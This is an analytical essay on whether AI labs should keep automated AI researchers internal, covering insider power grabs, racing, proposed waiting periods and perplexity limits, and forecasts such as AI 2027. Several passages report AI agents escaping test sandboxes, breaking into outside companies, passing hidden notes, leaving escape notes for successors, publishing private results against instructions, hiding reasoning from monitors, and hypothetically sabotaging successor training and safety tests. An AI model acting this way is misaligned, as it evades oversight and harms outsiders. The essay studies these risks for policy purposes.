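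Exclusive access is most likely when one lab keeps its best systems to itself. Secret loyalties are also harder to detect in a model that outsiders never examine, and an automated researcher could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. Several independent developers offer better protection against this than one developer with many customers. If the army, the courts and the police all used versions of one base model, a single hidden loyalty could affect all of them.

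There has been no AI-enabled coup to study, so the evidence for this danger is reasoning about how coups work and what future AI could do. Stix and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about labs' internal use of AI. They warn that a lab could accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They recommend that labs restrict which employees can use the strongest systems and set up an internal board to oversee that use.

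Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, though not necessarily with the public. A legislature, for example, could have access to the same system as the executive it oversees. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from most of Congress, and argues that hiding such a project from legislators should require extremely strong reasons.

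### Agents that shape their successors

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" that could begin if a lab unknowingly gave research work to such a system. The system could tamper with the data used to train the next model, or with the system that scores that model's answers, so that the new model shared its goals. It could also sabotage the tests meant to reveal the misalignment. The lab would then trust the new, more capable model with even more of the research.

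The first steps are plausible because standard tests recently failed to tell production models apart from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, and because less than 0.01% of agents' activity at both OpenAI and Anthropic reaches human safety reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues think the danger will rise sharply once agents make decisions as well as carry them out. An agent that set research priorities could favour designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time.

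Sabotage might be subtle. Transformer suggests that an agent could bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. It might do this without any hostile aim, for example if it concluded that less oversight would help it follow its instructions better.

The full cycle is still a hypothesis. The closest case Transformer describes falls well short of a model changing how its successor is trained. Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

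### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which stored the answers to the test. The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for it. According to Gioino, OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, and investigators later found that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. The agents had also broken into a second company.

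A day before that report, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had published its test results online despite instructions to keep them private. Later in July, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into three companies during its own tests, which lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

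Between them, the two companies' models broke into at least five outside companies during testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers, in comments to Transformer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made a similar argument eighteen months earlier. Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger the people who buy them, such as cars and toys, but an AI model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it.

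An accident with a model kept in-house can still have effects outside the lab, but wider access would create more places where an accident could start. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, the yearly chance of at least one incident would be 27% with three developers and 96% with thirty. Each of the thirty would have to reduce its own risk to about 1% to bring the total back to 27%.

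Most of the thirty would have weaker models than the leading labs. If they all rented their agents from one seller, that seller could monitor them and cut them off, but a single fault might affect them all at once. Wide access would probably lead to more accidents, but the worst single accident is more likely to come from a leading lab whose agents are building its next model.

### Racing between labs

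A government could send experts to inspect three labs much more easily than thirty. A lab with a large lead also has time to be careful. One that is four months ahead, for example, could spend two months on safety work and still be first.

This benefit disappears when a few labs are evenly matched. Automation also gives these labs more to gain from skipping human checks. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, including five hours in which people review the agents' work. Dropping the review makes the cycle only about 5% faster. If agents cut the other 95 hours to five, the review takes up half the cycle, and dropping it doubles the lab's speed. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the pressure to skip checks is strongest when labs believe an early lead could become permanent.

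Secrecy adds to the pressure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It says the pause in September had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals, but it stopped work on its most capable models before any such rules existed.

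Wide access to automated AI researchers makes winning matter less, since everyone will soon have the same tools, but it also leaves no lab far enough ahead to slow down for safety. Racing is therefore likely to be worst among a few secretive labs of similar strength. A single lab far ahead of the others would have the most time to be careful, but nothing would force it to use that time well, and its insiders would have the most power to abuse.

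American labs also worry about losing their lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. If American labs held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. Cutting the labs' computing power or their use of automated research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates weaken the argument that delaying releases would lose the lead, but they are less reassuring about delaying the research itself.

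### Failure to notice danger

People outside a lab are slower to notice danger in a model they can't use. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its model had published private test results. In the meantime, the company celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning the problem. Staff had noticed the problem, taken the model out of internal use, improved its safeguards and redeployed it, but outsiders had no chance to judge whether this was enough.

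Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that outsiders can't completely trust labs' accounts of their own models' safety. He said the tests that labs publish might not represent how the labs use the models. According to Gioino, Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to examine the agents' records "super, super unreliable". A lab that relies on similar tools could miss a problem even if it wanted to report it.

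Public scrutiny can work quickly, as it did with Fable 5's invisible safeguards, but nobody outside the lab could have objected to similar interference in a secret internal model. Such cases motivate the argument in Toh (2026), *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, that safeguards should also cover risky uses hidden from the public.

### Harms that no single actor controls

Customers who scrutinise AI models are best at finding faults that show up in one model. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more gradual problem. AI could make it much easier to achieve goals people can measure, but not the ones they really care about. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes without reducing crime. If enough organisations did this, their figures would keep improving while people lost the ability to steer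 society.

Andrew Critch described how competition could make this worse in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his example, companies hand management over to AI and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Any company that keeps slower human managers loses business. Together, the automated companies use up resources that people need to live, and no single company can prevent this by stopping.

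Critch's scenario requires many organisations to have capable AI, so wide access makes it more likely. The evidence is mostly theoretical, but Reed's programming example shows that the gap between measured and real success already exists on a small scale. Christiano's problem could also arise inside a single lab that trained its models to achieve high scores, though a lab at least has managers who can change the target, while nobody can change it for a whole market.

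### Staff who doubt that some models can be released

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors.

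Some of the sources thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if this hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has also installed a system called Control Room, which lets staff track and quickly stop the computing jobs that models run inside the company.

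Unnamed staff may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how senior they are or how many colleagues agree with them. Outsiders can't test the models either. The incidents in July and September make the concerns more credible but don't show that the newest models are too dangerous to release.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the labs and sell only products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. This would reduce misuse by customers. But the labs would still be using models they didn't trust, possibly to build even stronger ones.

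### Research with released models only

On the same day as the Axios report, Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that labs be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. He hopes this would reveal how fast AI is advancing and calm the race between labs. Using data from METR's report, he calculated that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on AECI, the company's capability index. The gap rises to 5.4 points if he counts the period when Fable was unavailable.

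Others have proposed a waiting period instead. In an essay published by early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that labs wait before using a new model to develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that the public should have the model throughout the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring testing but not public release, and cites a longer delay that the AI Futures Project has briefly discussed.

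| Proposal | Minimum wait before a model can help with AI research | Public release required? |
|---|---|---|
| Brinton | None after release | Yes |
| Patel | 90 days after release | Yes |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first, possibly longer later | No |
| annawang | 10 days of testing, possibly rising to 90 | No |
| AI Futures Project | Nine months after training | No |

Under Brinton's rule, outsiders would learn roughly how capable a model was before it began helping to build its successor. They might learn less about the risk of sabotage. Patel would let public models refuse to do advanced AI research, and would let Anthropic use Mythos internally as long as the more restricted Fable was on sale. Customers would then test a version that doesn't do the research that makes internal use dangerous.

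The cost of waiting depends on how much better each new model is at research. Suppose a lab normally produces a new model every four months, and each one makes research *m* times as fast as the one before. If the lab has to use the older model for the first three months, each cycle takes longer by:

extra time = 3 × (1 − 1/*m*) months

The wait adds half a month if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, and a month and a half if the model doubles the speed of research. A rule that slows the labs only a little today would therefore slow them more if AI became much better at AI research. This is useful if the aim is to slow a dangerous acceleration, but it also gives labs a growing reason to evade the rule, for example by releasing a model at a price that almost nobody would pay.

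Brinton's rule could also lead labs to release unsafe models sooner. At present, a lab that postpones a release loses sales but can keep using the model for research. Under the rule, it would lose the research use too, so it would be more tempted to cut its safety checks short. A 90-day wait like Patel's doesn't remove this temptation, because the 90 days begin only when the model goes on sale.

Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building its successor. He argues that a lab has to solve the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model with this work, since monitors that can't catch a user making a bioweapon won't catch rogue agents either. The argument works well for models that deceive their developers or escape from tests, but it is weaker for misuse. A model might be safe with a lab's vetted staff but unsafe with millions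 of strangers, some of whom would spend weeks looking for a jailbreak.

Competitors would also gain, because they could distil each new model sooner. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that following American work has already saved Chinese developers about seven months. Brinton still expects the United States to keep its lead.

annawang's version avoids most of these problems. A lab would send an auditor a short code calculated from the model's weights, called a hash. If the lab changed the weights, the code would change too, so the auditor could check which model had completed its wait without receiving a copy. The lab would have no reason to hurry a release, and an emergency exemption could let it use a new model early to stop one that was already causing harm. But the public wouldn't be able to try the model, and the tests would be only as good as the people running them.

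### Embedded evaluators and common limits

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a lab with access similar to its staff's. They could examine internal models without giving competitors anything to distil. Amodei called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. They would be especially useful against undetected danger and insider abuse, because they could see how staff and agents used a model day to day.

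METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve, but also how much a lab can still keep from the public. Partly because of Anthropic's redactions, Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. Evaluators who can't publish their evidence or stop a training run depend on the lab to act on what they find. It would also be much easier to find enough skilled evaluators for three labs than for thirty.

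OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed restraining every lab at once. In September he called for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. On 22 November he added that developers should agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible condition for crossing them is a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning, a method that Axios' sources said was failing.

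He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

Lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores that OpenAI published, which come from unseen parts of its own code. The last column converts each score into a typical probability, using the geometric mean:

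| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A lab can measure perplexity before it turns a model into a product, so it could learn that it was nearing a limit in time to stop. Mowshowitz called the measure a good candidate in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

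But small differences matter a great deal on this scale. The model that began solving open problems is only 0.06 away from the top of the range where OpenAI expects the next major abilities. Labs also test their models on different text, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said their scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no change in its perplexity. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much better automated researcher.

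Common limits address racing more directly than embedded evaluators do, because a lab that stops knows its rivals have to stop too. The labs would still need evaluators, or someone like them, to check for cheating. Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to one. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

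A limit would also have to cover developers who are behind. If only the American labs stopped, Chinese developers could catch up in six to seven months at their present pace, though they would probably take longer without newer American models to learn from. The American labs would then have to persuade them to stop as well or abandon the limit.

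## Forecasts of hoarded and widely shared research automation

A limit on automated research would matter most if one lab were about to pull away from the others, and forecasters disagree about whether that will happen. Their assumptions about access to the best models, leaks to competitors and the distribution of chips are a better guide to who will have automated researchers than the year they predict for very advanced AI, which is what people usually compare.

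### The models that stay in-house in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American lab called OpenBrain might automate its own research. The forecast draws on current trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its figures are assumptions, not evidence of what labs will do.

OpenBrain begins three to nine months ahead of its competitors and designs its models mainly to speed up AI research. The last column shows how much faster its algorithms improve than they would without AI. In the scenario, better algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the rest.

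| Model | Date in the scenario | Who can use it | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Agent-1 | Internal from late 2025, on sale from early 2026 | The public | 1.5 times, later 2 |
| Agent-1-mini | Late 2026 | The public | – |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | OpenBrain, and China after a theft in February | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | OpenBrain, with limited access for a few allies from August | 4 times, 10 by June |
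| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | The public | – |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | OpenBrain | About 50 times |

OpenBrain starts selling its models when others catch up. It releases Agent-1 after several public models, one of them open-weight, match Agent-1's predecessor. It releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, after other American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had six months earlier. This fits the licensing model, in which refusing to sell protects little once rivals offer equivalent models. OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because it is dangerous, but the company also wants to concentrate on its own research.

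In AI 2027, the fictional lab OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. This labour only quadruples the speed of algorithmic progress because of bottlenecks such as computing power. By June, 250,000 copies use 6% of OpenBrain's computing power and their experiments use another 25%. OpenBrain could therefore rent out another 250,000 copies with a further 6% of its computing power, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why it keeps Agent-3 in-house.

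In the scenario, OpenBrain holds 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. All American companies together hold 70%, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, holds 10%. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 but only two months behind a year later, helped by the stolen Agent-2 and a spy inside OpenBrain. Its AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain, mainly because DeepCent is short of chips.

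### Where the scenario depends on withholding

OpenBrain's automated researchers would speed up its own work even if it sold them, so it needs to withhold them only to keep others from speeding up as much. The other American companies together hold half of the world's AI computing power, two and a half times OpenBrain's share. If they could rent Agent-3 in March 2027, AI might advance just as quickly, but OpenBrain would probably share the lead.

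Withholding also leaves outsiders with little time to react. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes this to mean only external deployment, so British officials learn nothing about the models it keeps for internal use. Agent-4 is misaligned, and the public first hears about it in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo. Outside testers might have noticed the problem sooner, though wider access wouldn't have given Agent-4 better goals.

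The theft of Agent-2 shows that leaks don't necessarily make the outcome safer. DeepCent gets a complete model but still can't match OpenBrain, which has more chips and has already moved on to better models. However, the theft helps DeepCent stay close enough to frighten its rival. When OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4, other staff object that DeepCent is only two months behind. At 50 times the normal speed, two months bring more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress, although the scenario forecasts that research at that pace would quickly run into limits. If chips had been divided more evenly, the same theft could have produced two equal powers.

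### How the forecasters have graded themselves

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought progress from automated engineering to AI that outperforms people at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. By July 2025 they had pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

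In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario with events through the end of 2025. On measurable predictions, AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. The estimate ranged from 58% to 66%, depending on how the forecasters combined the results. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the forecasters trusted those figures less.

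The scenario places the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the forecast pace, it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, not counting any extra speed from automated research. The AI Futures Project also noted that AI's effect on the speed of research is hard to measure, so the grading may have been too harsh.

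By November, however, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, which Mowshowitz judged to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, they would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as before to produce the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. That is close to the threefold speed that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027 in the scenario. Across METR's range of plausible estimates, the figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4 times.

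These comparisons are about speed, and their results would be much the same whether the labs sold all their models or none, so they can't test the scenario's assumptions about access.

### Slow adoption in "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), appeared in the same month. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguished between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Even if methods improve quickly, people and organisations still have to change how they work.

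Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They cited a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

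They assumed knowledge would be hard to contain. Many people know how to build AI models, and the cost of building a model of a given quality keeps falling. They therefore thought attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies would probably fail, and would leave society dependent on a few suppliers if they succeeded. They preferred to make society more resilient, partly by supporting competition and open models.

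Slow adoption mainly limits what the leading lab can do outside AI research, much as Reed argues. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a rival lab could put a rented automated researcher to work in a day. If the leader won't rent one out, slow adoption in hospitals doesn't help the rival catch up. The claim that knowledge spreads matters more for the research lead, because it implies that the rival will soon build its own automated researcher.

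### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected AI's effects to be much larger than Narayanan and Kapoor did, but they too doubted that the important changes would happen inside a few labs. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, they calculated that research and development spending accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Investment in more equipment and other capital accounted for about half.

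Besides thinking, researchers handle equipment, coordinate projects and work with other people. Erdil and Barnett inferred from this that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, so companies would automate much ordinary work before, or at about the same time as, research. They also doubted that extra AI researchers could speed up software progress much without more computing power for experiments. On this view, AI companies get rich by putting AI to work across the economy, where everyone can see it.

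The opposing view had appeared a year earlier in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote. AI that was very good at research could then transform robotics and other fields. In this account, a lab could make a lot of progress before it needed many customers.

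Erdil and Barnett's figures measure the value of research to the whole economy, but a lab cares about its own gain. A training method might add almost nothing to national productivity this year and still put its owner ahead of every competitor. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect AI to spread through other industries than to expect labs to sell their automated AI researchers. Soon after publishing it, both men helped found Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI and has a commercial interest in broad automation.

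### Four pictures of automation from the CSET workshop

The participants in the July 2025 workshop at Georgetown often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities. In an "explosion", AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. In a "fizzle", AI takes over just as much of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going. In the "Amdahl's law" scenario, tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. In the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new work that only people can do. Toner and colleagues adapted their illustrations of the last two from Kapoor.

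If people remain central to research, staff who change jobs can take much of a lab's knowledge with them. If AI does nearly everything, more of that knowledge will be in model weights and experiment records, which a lab can lock away. An explosion might therefore make secrets easier to keep as well as more valuable.

New evidence may not persuade either side. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics can call this a sign of limited general ability, while people who expect an explosion can blame the software that connects the model to the computer. When AI automates more research tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

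Participants also disagreed about what an excellent AI researcher could do outside AI. That depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and on how much trial and error each field requires. If a system needs a lot of data and trial and error, society will have some time to respond between the automation of a lab's research and the first large effects elsewhere. But the participants broadly agreed that research could instead accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the lab.

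### The September 2026 paper on concentration

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) took up this danger in September 2026. The unusually broad group of researchers who wrote it includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

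Whether AI progress can speed up through better software alone depends partly on *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The paper cites central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

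The limited data suggest that a lack of computing power would make an intelligence explosion driven by software alone impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Using another model, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of his simulations. He concluded that AI is probably gaining abilities fast enough to support one, but that efficiency gains are borderline.

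Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion could undermine the checks between states, companies and branches of government, because these checks work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A country might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. People with secret or privileged access to the best systems could use them to manipulate important decision-makers. Chan and colleagues also share the worry of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about automated governments.

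The paper says that labs use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed, but it doesn't predict that labs will refuse to sell their systems. It also says the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and cites Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are four months behind. But at ten times today's pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of ordinary progress.

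The paper therefore recommends wide access along with compulsory reports on automated research, ways to limit its speed, and tools that would help citizens detect unlawful uses of AI. It warns that a badly designed limit could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

### The forecasts compared with 2026

In 2026 the labs mixed hoarding with sharing. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and published a proof from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic kept at least three models in-house, sold Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2.

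| Forecast | What it assumed | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The leader uses its best model privately and sells weaker ones | Labs had stronger unreleased models, though the known gaps lasted months |
| *AI 2027* | One lab is three to nine months ahead | No lasting leader among released models |
| *AI 2027* | China's best developer is six months behind in mid-2026 | ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months |
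| *Situational Awareness* | Open models fade | They stayed about four months behind |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Knowledge is hard to contain | Competitors distilled and matched released models, but unreleased ones are harder to judge |
| Erdil and Barnett | The money is in broad use | Anthropic's sales grew about 14-fold in a year |
| Chan and colleagues | Labs use new systems internally first | Anthropic and OpenAI both did |

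*AI 2027* correctly predicted that internal use would come before public release. It also predicted that researchers would be managing teams of AIs by January 2027, and by October 2026 most of OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at once. Its forecast of a single leading lab was less accurate, although rankings of released models might not show a lead that a lab had kept to itself.

The story's account of leakage is harder to judge, because its main leak is stolen weights, whereas the best-documented leaks of 2026 came from distillation of models on sale. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) said that the clearest miss among Aschenbrenner's main forecasts was his prediction that open models would fade, and that this miss had underappreciated consequences for his argument about geopolitics. A forecast that expects too few leaks will exaggerate how long a leader can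 go unmatched.

Anthropic's sales support Erdil and Barnett's view that broad use is valuable, but Anthropic also spent about two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and internal use. This combination is compatible with *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain earns money from released models while using its best ones to develop their successors. The sales are harder to reconcile with very slow adoption, though companies can spend heavily on AI long before they reorganise their work. The agents' failures in the open-ended tests by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues fit the expanding pie forecast better than the explosion forecast, but those tests covered only two research questions.

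The most important test of these forecasts has not yet happened, because no lab claims to have a complete automated researcher. When labs sold their models in 2026, the models still needed people and the labs needed revenue. Labs might behave differently with a system that could build its own successor. It is also unknown whether *r* would stay above 1 after full automation, whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields, and whether rivals would catch up with a lab that sold them nothing.

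In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first withholds a model indefinitely in January 2027. Until then, it releases each important model within months, much as real labs have done. We therefore can't tell from the events of 2026 whether a leading lab would later keep its best model off the market for most of a year, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.
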